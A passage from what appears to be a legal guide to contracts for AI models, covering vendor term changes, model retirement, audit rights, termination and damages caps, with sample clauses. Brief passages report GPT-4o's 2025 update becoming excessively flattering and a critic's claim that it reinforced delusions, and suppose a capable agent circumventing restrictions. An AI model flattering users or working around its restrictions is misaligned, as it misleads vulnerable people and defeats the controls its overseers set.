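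State legislators have also taken up outside evaluation and audit. Illinois's SB 315 deals with independent audits. In California, the 2025 text of AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 originally proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers that obtained certification. State AI bills often change substantially before enactment, and some never pass, so a buyer should check each bill's status, final text and starting date before basing contract terms on it.

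Even under a strong audit law, customers would still need audit terms in their contracts. A statute can require a vendor to commission an audit without giving customers the right to read the result, just as California's incident reports go to the state and not to buyers. A register of auditors would help the parties choose one, but registration would not prove that an auditor can test a model for dangerous capabilities. If certification gives a developer legal protection, the developer may have less reason to fix problems the certifier missed.

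A buyer can still use these arrangements to avoid building its own. The vendor will already be paying for the evaluators, and it will find it awkward to refuse a customer a promise it has made to the public. The contract could provide:

> (1) Vendor will maintain the outside evaluation and audit it has publicly committed to or that the law requires, and will apply it to the models Customer uses. (2) Within 30 days after receiving a resulting report, Vendor will send Customer a copy, omitting only details that would help an attacker or that the law protects. (3) Vendor will tell Customer within 30 days if an evaluator loses access, stops before finishing, or objects in writing to the release of a model. (4) If no independent body has evaluated a model Customer uses within the past 12 months, Vendor will promptly offer access to an evaluator listed in the Schedule.

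Paragraph 4 protects the buyer if the pledge lapses or a bill fails. However, under the whole approach the buyer accepts whatever scope the vendor and the evaluator have agreed. A buyer with a particular worry, such as agents working inside its own network, should name that subject in the schedule.

### Whether buyers could use the results

A vendor may object that customers such as a hospital's procurement team cannot judge whether a model's score on a hacking test is alarming, and that a technical report may cause them needless panic or false comfort. ThoughtRiver, which generally writes for buyers as well as suppliers, warns that an AI audit can be "a fool's errand" and advises using the right sparingly.

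The objection is correct about raw results, but a buyer can ask for something simpler. The evaluator could state whether it got the access it requested, whether it finished, whether it tested the version on sale, and whether the vendor released the model over the evaluator's objection. A lawyer can understand those answers and call in a specialist if any are bad. Companies already handle SOC 2 reports this way, with a security adviser reading the exceptions for people who could not test a firewall themselves. Buyers who share an evaluation can also share the cost of the specialist.

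A plain answer such as "no objection" can still mislead, because it looks the same on a form whether the evaluator had three days with restricted access or three months with full access. Finding nothing in three restricted days shows very little. The summary should therefore give the time spent and the main limits on the work.

The right to appoint an evaluator is harder to justify than other audit rights, because a buyer that cannot understand an evaluation will also struggle to commission one. It makes sense mainly for companies with their own security teams, or for those whose regulators expect it, such as the banks and insurers that have audit rights under EU financial law. A firm that uses a model to draft marketing copy would do better to use its bargaining power to negotiate other terms.

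## Changes after signature: new terms and new models

An outside evaluation covers one version of a model, and a negotiated safety clause is part of one version of the vendor's terms. The vendor can replace the model or the terms during the contract, under different clauses and with different notice.

### How OpenAI changes its terms

Clause 16.13 of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets OpenAI update the agreement or its policies by giving "reasonable notice", which can be a post on its website. If OpenAI decides "in its sole judgment" that an update materially affects the customer's rights or obligations, it must give at least thirty days' notice. Any other update applies from the day OpenAI posts it, and an update needed to comply with the law can take effect in less than thirty days.

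A customer accepts an update by continuing to use the service. A customer that objects may stop using it or terminate "under Section 11". But Section 11 lets a customer terminate only if OpenAI materially breaches the contract, closes down or becomes insolvent, and an update that follows clause 16.13 is not a breach. A tribunal might read the clause as a separate right to leave, but a customer with a large minimum commitment would take a risk by relying on that.

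The clause exempts order forms from an update if the customer and OpenAI both signed them before OpenAI notified the customer of it, unless the change is needed to comply with the law. Terms for a service or feature that OpenAI launched after signature still apply from the customer's first use of it.

A purchase through OpenAI's web page does not qualify, because the clause excludes "an automated ordering page". An order form signed with a reseller probably doesn't either, since OpenAI has not signed it. A customer can also lose the protection by accident, because the agreement applies the versions of OpenAI's policies in force at the start of the agreement, the most recent order form or the last renewal, whichever is latest. A company that signs a form for fifty extra users could therefore accept every policy change since its original contract. That form should state that the earlier versions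 continue to apply.

The exception also keeps old texts in force for years. A customer that signed a three-year order form in June 2025 is probably still on the May 2025 text and could remain on it until mid-2028. According to ConductAtlas's dates, OpenAI updated the agreement a month before the current text took effect, which fits the thirty-day rule. The April 2026 version for US government buyers keeps clause 16.13 under the same number, with changes in the buyers' favour, so the commercial agreement very probably still has the clause.

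OpenAI changes its Service Terms more often than the main agreement. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new section on downloaded software and code on 2 June 2026 and another with disclaimers for financial services features on 11 September. The Service Terms take precedence over the main agreement, so a buyer that monitors only the agreement could miss a change that overrides it.

### One policy change, two customers

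Suppose two private security firms use an OpenAI model to decide which visitors to turn away from shopping centres. On 1 March OpenAI adds private security to the sensitive areas where a person must review high-stakes decisions.

The first firm bought access through the web page and renews monthly. If OpenAI judges the change material, the new rule binds the firm from 31 March. If OpenAI considers the change a clarification of an existing rule, the new rule binds the firm from 1 March, perhaps before anyone at the firm has read it. The firm could argue that the definition of OpenAI's policies fixes the version in force at its last renewal, but because it renews monthly, this would delay the rule by a few weeks at most. The argument is also doubtful, because the exception for signed order forms would have little purpose if the definition already fixed the policies for every customer. Once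 the rule applies, a fully automated refusal breaks the contract, and OpenAI can suspend the firm.

The second firm signed a two-year order form the previous September. The new rule does not bind it until that term ends, eighteen months after the change. If the firm buys more capacity before then, it must make sure the new order form does not bring in the new policy. OpenAI could still suspend the firm to prevent a Security Emergency, which includes a credible risk of harm to a third party.

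The second firm keeps the terms it paid for, but the visitors it turns away wait eighteen months for a human review, which should concern a buyer that cares about outsiders. The firm could instead agree to adopt new usage restrictions within sixty days if they address a risk of harm to others, and keep all other terms fixed until renewal.

### Anthropic, Amazon and government buyers

Under clause M.3 of its Commercial Terms, Anthropic can update the terms at any time. Updates take effect thirty days after Anthropic posts them or the customer otherwise receives notice, but changes made in response to new law apply at once. The clause does not let Anthropic decide which updates are material, so even small ones wait thirty days. Clause M.9 treats the Usage Policy and the service-specific terms as part of the Commercial Terms, so the same period should apply to changes to them.

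Anthropic's terms contain no exception for signed order forms, so a buyer that negotiates an amendment should state in it that later updates under M.3 do not alter it. That may not be enough, because clause I.2 lets Anthropic end the contract for convenience on thirty days' notice. Unless the amendment removes that right, Anthropic could end a three-year promise of fixed terms early.

Customers that reach a model through a cloud firm must also follow the cloud firm's terms. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Terms Modification* quotes Amazon Web Services' right to "change, discontinue, or deprecate any of the Services" and its promise to notify customers of material changes or discontinuation. The quoted sentences set no notice period. For companies that buy Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic's service-specific terms say a new price can take effect thirty days after either Anthropic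 or the cloud firm posts it, so these customers need to watch both pages.

Companies may get no warning of changes to Anthropic's terms if their software contracts bind them to the "most current version" of those terms, as in Law Insider's sample clause.

US government buyers have a stronger position. Under the April 2026 version of clause 16.13, OpenAI may make only non-material updates on its own, and material updates take effect only when both parties sign them. OpenAI accepted this because procurement rules required it to, so a private buyer cannot expect the same result just by asking. But a private buyer can propose the same wording for a few clauses, such as those on incident notice and safety commitments.

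### How far the law limits one-sided changes

Courts and legislatures have restricted clauses like these mainly to protect consumers. Some of the rules also cover businesses, but they often don't apply because of the vendors' choice of law and the subject of the clause.

California law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court refused to hold a telephone customer to new terms that the company had only posted on its website. The court reasoned that parties to a contract have no duty to keep checking whether the other side has changed it. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California court held that a bank's power to change its terms did not allow it to introduce mandatory arbitration, a subject the original contract had not covered.

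Both decisions protected individuals, and a business would find them harder to use against clause 16.13, in which it agreed in advance that a web post could count as notice. California's implied duty of good faith adds little, because the state's supreme court held in *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), a commercial lease dispute, that the duty cannot forbid what the contract expressly permits. Case law offers more help against retroactive changes, since several American courts have refused to enforce arbitration clauses that a company could rewrite for existing disputes. Both vendors avoid that problem by excluding past disputes or retroactive changes.

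Section 3 of the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 protects businesses that deal on the other party's written standard terms. The party that wrote them cannot use a term to supply something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, unless the term is reasonable. An unlimited power to swap models might fail that test, though stating the power in the contract also affects what the customer can reasonably expect. The section fits new usage policies poorly, because they change the customer's duties, not the vendor's performance. The Court of Appeal drew that distinction in *Paragon Finance v Nash* (2001), a case about a lender's power to raise interest rates, but it also held that the lender could not use the power dishonestly or arbitrarily.

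Few customers of OpenAI or Anthropic could rely on the Act, because both vendors apply Irish law to UK businesses. The Act overrides a choice of foreign law only if the vendor imposed it wholly or mainly to evade the Act. That would be hard to prove against companies that apply Irish law to customers across Europe. Irish law has no equivalent general test for contracts between businesses. The Act matters more to a British company that buys the model as part of a British firm's software, under a contract governed by English law.

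German law is stricter. Section 307 of the Civil Code invalidates standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other party, including another business. Section 308 invalidates terms that let one party change the performance it promised, unless the change is reasonable for the other side. It formally protects only consumers, but German courts use it as a guide in business cases. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice struck down a bank's clause that treated customers' silence as consent to almost any change, which is similar to treating continued use as acceptance. That was a consumer case, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to businesses.

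EU rules generally let businesses choose the governing law, so a Berlin company that contracts with Anthropic Ireland under Irish law does not get these protections. It would get them by buying from a German reseller or software firm whose contract applies German law. The German rules do not cover individually negotiated terms, so a customer that negotiates a slightly better amendment clause may lose the right to challenge it. German courts set a high standard for what counts as negotiation, which reduces this risk.

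Article 13 of the EU's Data Act makes an unfair term non-binding when one business has unilaterally imposed it on another. It applies to contracts made after 12 September 2025, whichever member state's law governs them. It covers only terms on access to and use of data, and on liability and remedies for breaking data-related obligations, so the security firms in the example could not use it against a new rule on human review. A customer would have a better case against a term that let the vendor start keeping prompts it had promised to delete.

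Article 13 also applies only if the customer tried to negotiate the term and could not influence it. A company that clicks "I agree" without trying to negotiate therefore cannot use Article 13. A short email before acceptance, asking the vendor to change its amendment clause and its rules on data, would preserve the argument.

### Retirement, changing names and fixed versions

Clause 16.13 governs documents. Clause 2.3 separately allows OpenAI to "update the Services periodically", so the model can change even for a customer whose signed order form freezes its terms.

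Software requests a model by name. Some names, such as those ending in "chat-latest", refer to whatever version the vendor currently prefers, so the vendor can replace the model without the customer changing anything. Other names include a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and identify one fixed version, or snapshot. A customer that uses the dated name has pinned that version for as long as the vendor serves it. Staff who work in ChatGPT have no such control. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the update had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and began to withdraw the update within days.

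Vendors eventually retire pinned versions. In OpenAI's documentation, an active model has no announced end date, a deprecated model still works but has a shutdown date, and a model that has been shut down accepts no requests. OpenAI promises to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also sells OpenAI's models, the deprecation date is the day a model closes to new customers, and some models skip that stage. A contract that promises notice of "deprecation" without defining it could therefore mean different things on the two platforms.

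A secondary guide, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, lists OpenAI's minimum notice periods as three months for specialised variants, including its chat and coding versions, and as little as two weeks for preview models. It also says OpenAI may shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page; *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces an OpenAI email; and, for Azure, *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, from the change-tracking service Intertwinesys.

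| Provider and product | Dates in 2026 | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first group of older snapshots | Announced 22 April, shutdown 23 July | 92 days |
| OpenAI, older image models | Announced 2 June, shutdown 1 December | 182 days |
| OpenAI, Agent Builder (a tool for making agents) | Announced 3 June, shutdown 30 November | 180 days |
| Azure, GPT-4.1 | Closed to new customers 14 April, retirement 14 October | 183 days |
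| Azure, GPT-4o on standard deployments | Automatic upgrades from 9 March, retirement 31 March | 22 days |

The Azure intervals measure how long each stage lasted, and Microsoft may have published the dates earlier. In their 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and Amazon promised at least six months for models on Bedrock. A buyer should check the current documentation from both companies before signing.

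These periods appear in documentation that the vendors can edit. An OpenAI customer could argue that the documentation warranty in clause 12.1 makes the periods binding. That argument is stronger here than for the safety framework, since a retirement schedule describes how the service operates. But the warranty would apply to the documentation as it changed. An order form that states a number of days avoids the dispute.

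Most multi-year contracts will outlast the model the buyer tested. According to Private DevOps, a consultancy that tracks model shutdowns, the versions OpenAI will shut down in December 2026 include GPT-5 from August 2025 and o3 from April 2025. Those versions will have lasted about sixteen and twenty months. Azure sets its own shutdown dates, so a company that uses the same model on both platforms may have two deadlines.

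Some companies fine-tune a model, meaning that they train it further on their own examples. Under the schedule on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing active customers cannot create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, but their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI deprecates the underlying base model. After that, a company that had fine-tuned a model to handle sensitive questions carefully would have to reproduce that behaviour by some other method.

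### The five-day window in clause 2.3

If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", clause 2.3 requires OpenAI to email the customer at the address on its account. The customer may then terminate the agreement by giving thirty days' written notice within five business days of receiving OpenAI's notice. The clause excludes beta features. It does not give OpenAI sole judgment over what counts as a material reduction, so an arbitrator could decide that question independently.

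The timing makes this right to leave difficult to use. Suppose OpenAI had treated its email of Tuesday 2 June 2026 about the older image models as a notice under clause 2.3. A customer would have had until 9 June to decide whether to leave because of a shutdown planned for 1 December. If it gave notice on 9 June, its contract would have ended on 9 July, almost five months before the shutdown. If it waited past 9 June to test the replacement, it would have lost the right to leave under this clause. The email might also go to an administrator who does not handle contracts, and under clause 16.5 a notice sent to the administrator's address counts as given when OpenAI sends it.

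OpenAI could also deny that the clause applies by arguing that functionality has increased, since a replacement model usually does more than the old one. A safety-minded buyer would worry about a model that writes better code but follows the customer's restrictions less reliably, and the word "functionality" does not clearly cover that change.

OpenAI gives customers more time when it adds an outside company to handle personal data. Its data processing addendum allows them thirty days to object, with a right to leave and a refund of prepaid fees. Government buyers also receive a refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service they contracted for, and the government addendum blocks any "material reduction in Services" until an authorised official consents. Commercial buyers are unlikely to obtain that veto, but the thirty-day objection period for new subcontractors is a reasonable precedent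 for new models.

### Why a new model needs a new approval

A buyer's approval of an AI tool depends on evidence about one model. Suppose a hospital tests a tool that drafts discharge letters. Staff check several hundred letters for wrong doses, write instructions that prevent the errors they find, and decide which letters a doctor must read in full. The safety committee then approves the tool. If the vendor replaces the model, the hospital no longer has evidence that its instructions work. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but omit allergies more often, or it may respond differently to an instruction.

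The risk increases with agents, because the buyer has tested what an agent does with particular permissions. A more capable model might find a way around a restriction that its predecessor never tried to bypass, so even an improvement can invalidate the buyer's earlier tests.

How a vendor retires a model also affects safety. Private DevOps reports that requests for a retired OpenAI snapshot return an error, so the hospital's tool would stop working, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. On Azure, standard deployments of GPT-4o began upgrading automatically three weeks before the retirement date, so a customer that had missed the warning would have kept receiving answers, but from a model it had not tested. ChatGPT also moves existing conversations to newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

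Automatic replacement is the better choice for marketing copy, but for discharge letters the hospital would be safer with an error and a plan for writing them by hand. The contract should let the buyer choose between them.

### A sample model-change clause

The clause below adds a system card to the notice. A system card describes how the developer tested a new model and what risks it found. The final paragraph covers changes to the vendor's terms.

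> (1) "Approved Model" means each model version listed in this Order Form. Vendor will answer Customer's requests only with an Approved Model, and will tell Customer before materially weakening the safeguards that operate with one. (2) Vendor will give the contacts named in this Order Form at least 180 days' written notice before withdrawing an Approved Model, and will propose a replacement. (3) At least 120 days before the withdrawal, Vendor will give Customer access to the replacement for testing, its system card, and a description of known differences in accuracy, refusals and tool use. (4) The replacement becomes an Approved Model if Customer accepts it in writing. If it fails Customer's documented tests, Vendor will on request keep the old model available for up to 90 more days. (5) Customer may instead end this Order Form at any time between the notice and the withdrawal, without owing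 the rest of any minimum commitment. Requests for a withdrawn model will return an error unless Customer has accepted a replacement. (6) Vendor may withdraw or restrict an Approved Model sooner if the officer responsible for its safety framework decides in good faith that continued use creates a serious risk of harm that Vendor cannot reasonably reduce in another way. Vendor will do the same for all customers whose use creates that risk, including those on cloud platforms, and will give Customer written reasons within five business days. Customer may then end this Order Form on the terms in paragraph 5. (7) Changes Vendor makes to its standard terms or policies after signature will not apply to Customer before renewal, unless the law requires them or Customer agrees in writing. However, Vendor may add a usage restriction on 60 days' notice to address a risk of harm to others.

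OpenAI's June 2026 notice for the image models would have met the 180-day period in paragraph 2, but its April notice for the first group of older snapshots would have fallen 88 days short. The clause would therefore bind OpenAI to its better practice. The clause would not suit preview models, which vendors withdraw too quickly, so a buyer should not list one as an Approved Model for important work.

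Vendors sometimes keep a model available longer for business customers. For example, companies on ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans could use GPT-4o inside Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer has tailored) until 3 April 2026. The 90-day extension in paragraph 4 requires the vendor to reserve hardware for a model that few customers still use, so the vendor could fairly charge for it or insist on an agreed minimum volume of use.

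The system card in paragraph 3 will not show whether the new model leaves out allergies, because developers mostly test for general dangers and abilities. It can still show whether the model has a new capability that calls for extra precautions, such as finding security flaws. The hospital also needs the 120 days to repeat its own tests and get a new approval.

When a buyer gets the model through another company's software, the software company holds the account, so it receives the vendor's notices and chooses the replacement model. The buyer's contract with the software company should require it to forward each notice within a few days and let the buyer test the new model before the switch.

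### When the old model is the danger

Vendors can fairly object that a thousand contracts guaranteeing a version would stop them from quickly withdrawing a model that proved harmful in use.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery, to mirroring users' emotions and to reinforcing delusions. He considered these traits fundamentally unsafe, though users could mistake them for care. He also saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. If he was right, customers' wish to keep a model is weak evidence that they should have it.

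The objection justifies an exception for dangerous models, but not an unlimited right to withdraw any model. OpenAI retires many models for other reasons. It said it shut down models in April 2026 to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. The sample clause would have required the full notice period for those models, while allowing immediate withdrawal of a model that encouraged delusions.

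Paragraph 6 leaves the safety decision with the vendor, which has the evidence and may need to act within hours. To keep the vendor from using safety as a pretext, the paragraph requires it to give reasons and treat other customers the same way. If a vendor told the hospital that a model was too dangerous to keep available but went on selling it for similar work through a cloud firm, the hospital would have good evidence of a breach. The vendor could still distinguish between uses. If a model mirrored users' emotions, for example, the vendor might withdraw it from an app for lonely teenagers, where the fault is serious, but leave it in a program that sorts invoices, where the fault is minor.

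The newer model is not always the safer choice. Older models may lack recent safeguards, and attackers have had longer to learn how to defeat the safeguards those models do have. Newer models are usually more capable, so they can do more damage when their safeguards fail. A vendor can sometimes make an older model safer without withdrawing it, by placing stronger filters around it. Paragraph 1 allows this without notice, which it requires only when safeguards become weaker. But a new filter can also block legitimate uses, such as a hospital's questions about opioid doses. A buyer in such a field should ask the vendor to name a contact who can correct wrong refusals within a day.

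## Ending the contract, and what a broken safety promise is worth

A customer may want to end its contract because it distrusts a replacement model or learns that its vendor has dropped a safeguard. Under OpenAI's standard terms, a customer with a minimum commitment usually cannot leave early without paying for the rest of the term.

### The exits in the standard terms

The general termination right in OpenAI's agreement, clause 11.2, covers only an uncured material breach, business closure or insolvency. The insolvency ground may not help, since US bankruptcy law generally stops a customer from ending a contract just because its vendor has filed for bankruptcy.

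Clause 6.1 makes a minimum commitment "non-cancellable" unless the law or the agreement permits otherwise. Under clause 11.3, the customer must pay the unpaid part on termination unless it leaves "for cause".

| Event | Can OpenAI's customer leave? | Unpaid commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fails to cure a material breach (11.2) | Yes, after thirty days | Clause 11.3 does not make it due |
| An update materially reduces functionality (2.3) | Yes, if it gives notice within five business days | Unclear |
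| OpenAI weakens its security measures (5.1) | Yes, within five business days | Unclear |
| OpenAI changes its terms (16.13) | The clause refers back to section 11, so perhaps only for breach or insolvency | Due, if the customer leaves without cause |
| Another company takes over OpenAI's business (16.7) | No, though OpenAI must give thirty days' notice | Continues |
| The term ends (1.2) | Yes, if it gives notice thirty days before renewal | None for the expired term |

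The two unclear entries are unclear because the words "for cause" are undefined. If OpenAI argued that they mean a breach, a customer could point to an older version of OpenAI's rule on new data subcontractors, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Processing Requirements Clause in Contracts*. Under that rule, either side may end the affected services "for cause" if the parties cannot resolve the customer's objection, even though OpenAI has broken no promise. But an arbitrator could also conclude that OpenAI writes "for cause" when it means to allow such an exit, and did not write it in clauses 2.3 and 5.1. One sentence in an order form can settle the matter.

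The renewal deadline is easy to miss. If an order form renews automatically, the new term lasts as long as the old one, so a customer that gives notice a day late on a two-year term could be bound for two more years. ConductAtlas (2026) found that the thirty-day requirement was still in OpenAI's text in July 2026. A buyer that wants to reconsider its vendor's safety record before each renewal should schedule that review well before the deadline.

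A takeover could also change the vendor's attitude to safety, and the commercial agreement gives the customer no say in whether one happens. US government contracts can't be assigned without the buyer's prior approval, and they have no clause making unpaid commitments due on termination.

Clause 16.9 excuses both sides for events beyond their control, including government action, "except for payment obligations". If a regulator ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, OpenAI might owe nothing for the interruption while the customer still owed its minimum payment. ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026) quotes this wording from the text dated 1 January 2026.

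Anthropic's customers can leave for convenience by giving notice, under the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Termination for Convenience with Asymmetric Notice* as it stood in May 2026. Anthropic must give thirty days' notice to end the contract, unless it reasonably believes the law prohibits it from serving the customer. A right to leave over safety matters mainly to a customer that commits to a minimum spend in return for a discount, because Anthropic will probably ask that customer to give up the right to leave for convenience, or to pay the balance on leaving.

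ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI's 2026 text directly on non-refundable fees and the bar on indirect damages. The twelve-month cap, non-cancellable commitments and arbitration appear only in its software-generated summary, so a buyer should check the wording of those clauses before relying on the summary.

### A $10 million commitment

Suppose an insurer signs a two-year order form with a vendor that uses OpenAI's terms, and commits to spend $10 million. In the first year it uses and pays for $4 million of service. It expects to use the remaining $6 million in the second year, at $500,000 a month. On the first day of the second year, the vendor stops letting outside evaluators test its models before release.

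If the contract contains no safety promise, the vendor has broken nothing. The insurer could stop using the model, but it would then have paid $10 million for $4 million of service.

Suppose the vendor had promised to keep the evaluators, but the contract gave no special remedy. The insurer has to give notice of a material breach and wait thirty days, which costs it $500,000. If the vendor does not restore access, the insurer can end the contract and claim its direct losses. If a comparable service costs $550,000 a month elsewhere, the extra cost over the remaining eleven months is $550,000.

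All of this depends on an arbitrator agreeing the breach was material. The vendor would argue that the model still sorts insurance claims as well as before. If the arbitrator accepted that, the insurer would have had no right to leave and would owe the full $6 million, on top of what it was paying the new supplier. With even odds, its expected debt to the vendor is $3.25 million (half of $500,000 plus half of $6 million). The vendor knows that few finance directors would take that risk over a principle.

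With a safety termination clause, the insurer can end the contract because the vendor stopped the evaluations, whether or not an arbitrator would consider that a material breach. If leaving takes three months, the insurer pays $1.5 million for the service it uses in that time and nothing more.

| Contract | Insurer owes for year two | Insurer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms, no safety promise | $6 million | Nothing |
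| Safety promise, arbitrator finds a material breach | $500,000 | $550,000 in extra costs |
| Safety promise, arbitrator finds a minor breach after the insurer has left | $6 million | Little or nothing |
| Safety termination clause, insurer leaves after three months | $1.5 million | A refund of anything it prepaid for later months |

The termination clause is worth $4.5 million to the insurer compared with the standard terms. None of that is compensation; it comes from letting the insurer stop buying a service it no longer wants.

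ServiceNow's deal with OpenAI includes a revenue commitment, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by SiliconANGLE.

### Why damages are worth little

Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The insurer's claims would have been sorted the same way with or without the evaluators. Unless the insurer switches to a more expensive vendor, it has lost almost nothing, so California law allows only nominal damages, a token sum.

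The insurer could argue that it paid for an evaluated model and received a less valuable one. But if the vendor charges customers without the safety promise the same price, the promise seems to have no market value. A buyer could create better evidence by paying for the safety schedule separately. An order form that lists it at $100,000 a year would at least show what both sides thought it was worth.

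Clause 14.1 excludes the larger losses. Neither side can recover indirect losses, including lost profits, with four exceptions:

- gross negligence or wilful misconduct by either side;
- the customer's breach of the usage restrictions in clause 3.3;
- OpenAI's breach of its security measures in clause 5.1;
- either side's breach of confidentiality.

A customer that bypasses OpenAI's safeguards can therefore be liable for OpenAI's indirect losses, but OpenAI would not normally be liable for a customer's indirect losses if it abandoned a safeguard it had promised to maintain. A buyer could narrow this difference if the order form treated a breach of the safety schedule as a breach of clause 5.1 for the purposes of clause 14.1.

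Even then, the twelve-month cap in clause 14.2 applies, except to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, and the customer's payment obligations. In the example, the vendor's liability is capped at $4 million, while the insurer's $6 million debt is uncapped. If the vendor had broken its promise one month into the contract, the cap would have been about $333,000 and the unpaid commitment about $9.7 million.

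Two groups of customers may recover even less. The cap counts only money "paid to OpenAI", so OpenAI could argue that the cap is zero for a customer that paid a reseller. Clause 12.3 excludes all liability for beta services, which would include liability for breaking a safety promise about a preview model, unless the order form says otherwise.

The exception for wilful misconduct may not cover a vendor that ends its evaluations, even though the vendor does so on purpose. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), New York's highest court held that "willful acts" in a similar clause did not cover a breach motivated by the company's own economic interest. California courts need not follow that decision, but an arbitrator might find it persuasive. The law outside the contract does not help much either. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme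 Court held that a company cannot limit its damages for wilful injury, but can limit them for a pure breach of contract that violates no independent duty. A safety clause should therefore state that a knowing breach counts as wilful misconduct. Vendors will resist this, since it removes the cap entirely.

OpenAI accepts uncapped liability elsewhere. Clause 13.1 exempts the output indemnity in its Service Terms from any cap, though OpenAI excludes some products, such as its tool for creating synthetic voices from text prompts. Intellectual property claims are fairly predictable in size, and OpenAI can reduce them with filters. Neither is true of a catastrophe caused by a model, which helps explain why vendors treat the two risks so differently.

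#### People outside the contract

The people most likely to be harmed when a vendor abandons a safeguard cannot enforce its promise to keep it. California lets outsiders enforce a contract only if, among other conditions, the parties had a motivating purpose to benefit them, as the state's supreme court explained in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). Clause 16.10, which denies outsiders any rights, makes that nearly impossible to show. Irish law has no general rule allowing outsiders to sue.

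A buyer could ask for an exception, but no vendor would accept one that let an unlimited number of people bring claims. A narrower exception would let one named body, such as an evaluator, enforce only the duty to disclose. In Ireland, that body would have to become a party to the contract.

An injured outsider can still sue the vendor for negligence, because the cap and the arbitration clause do not bind someone who never agreed to them. However, if the claim relates to the customer's application, OpenAI could pass the cost to the customer under the uncapped indemnity in clause 13.2. The insurer could then have to pay for harm that the missing evaluation would have prevented. Removing that indemnity where the vendor's breach contributed to the harm may be worth more to the customer than any right to damages.

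#### Arbitration

A customer that wants a ruling has to go to arbitration. OpenAI's terms first require the customer to fill in a form and allow sixty days for informal talks. The side that starts the case pays the filing fees, and a single arbitrator decides it, usually without a public judgment. Other customers with the same complaint must bring their own cases and may never hear about this one.

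Arbitration clauses and class-action bans are common in the online terms of generative AI tools, though less so than in other online markets. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found that 51% of 86 tools required arbitration and 47% barred class actions, compared with 66% and 65% in an earlier survey of other industries. A large majority of the AI terms also capped damages tightly and excluded whole categories of them. Many of the arbitration clauses left intellectual property disputes to the courts, as OpenAI's does. The sample covers widely available tools, so it does not show what large customers negotiate.

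Arbitration can help in a safety dispute because a vendor will hand over test results more readily in a private hearing than in open court, and the parties can agree on an arbitrator who understands the results.

### Remedies that could work

If damages are nearly worthless, the contract has to specify what happens after a breach. Each remedy has its own legal limits.

**Termination with a refund** is the easiest remedy to enforce, because the customer can act without proving loss. The clause must make the exit for cause and limit what the customer owes to what it has used. It should also name prepaid credits, because OpenAI, for example, covers them in a separate document, its *Service credit terms* (2026), and could dispute whether they are "fees". If the vendor is insolvent, the customer will probably have to claim its refund alongside other unsecured creditors.

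The standard cure period makes little sense for some breaches, since a vendor cannot test a model before a release that has already happened. Clause 11.3 ends the customer's access immediately on termination, so a customer that depends on the model needs a transition period. A customer should also act within a fixed time after learning of a breach, because if it keeps using the service for a year, the vendor can argue that the customer chose to continue.

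**Release from the commitment** lets the customer keep using the service without a minimum spend. It suits a buyer that cannot move quickly, and it immediately reduces the vendor's guaranteed income. There are few legal obstacles because the release itself requires no payment. But clause 1.2 allows OpenAI to reduce or remove discounts when a customer lowers its commitment. Without a price guarantee, the insurer could be released from its $6 million minimum but pay more for each request.

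**Fixed payments** avoid the need to prove loss because the contract sets the sum in advance. California enforces such a sum between businesses unless it was unreasonable when they signed. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), the state's supreme court held that a sum is an unenforceable penalty if it has no reasonable relationship to the range of losses the parties could have expected. Irish courts are stricter. In *Sheehan v Breccia* (2018), the Court of Appeal kept the older test, under which the sum must be a genuine estimate of the likely loss.

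The sum must therefore reflect the customer's own costs, not the danger to the public. The insurer might estimate that after a breach it would spend $60,000 on repeating its tests, $140,000 on an outside security firm and $50,000 on lawyers. A payment of $250,000 would then be defensible, especially if the insurer kept the calculation. A payment of $5 million, chosen because it might deter the vendor, probably would not be. Sending the money to a safety charity would not make an excessive sum defensible.

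**Orders to perform** are attractive because courts generally order someone to keep a contract only when damages are inadequate, as they are for a promise that protects outsiders. OpenAI already accepts this reasoning for confidential information in clause 7.4, which states that damages alone would not be a sufficient remedy for a leak and lets the injured side seek a court-style order. A safety clause can use the same wording.

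An arbitrator could readily order a vendor to hand over a report or restore an evaluator's access. An order to withhold a model from every other customer is far less likely, because it would affect people outside the case and someone would have to supervise it. The vendor could also release the model during the sixty days of informal talks. California law lets a party ask a court for temporary relief if an arbitration award would otherwise come too late to matter, but the order form should confirm that right. Clause 15.8 also preserves claims for "public injunctive relief", which covers orders that mainly benefit the general public. California courts developed that idea in consumer cases, and a company suing over its own negotiated contract would struggle to use it.

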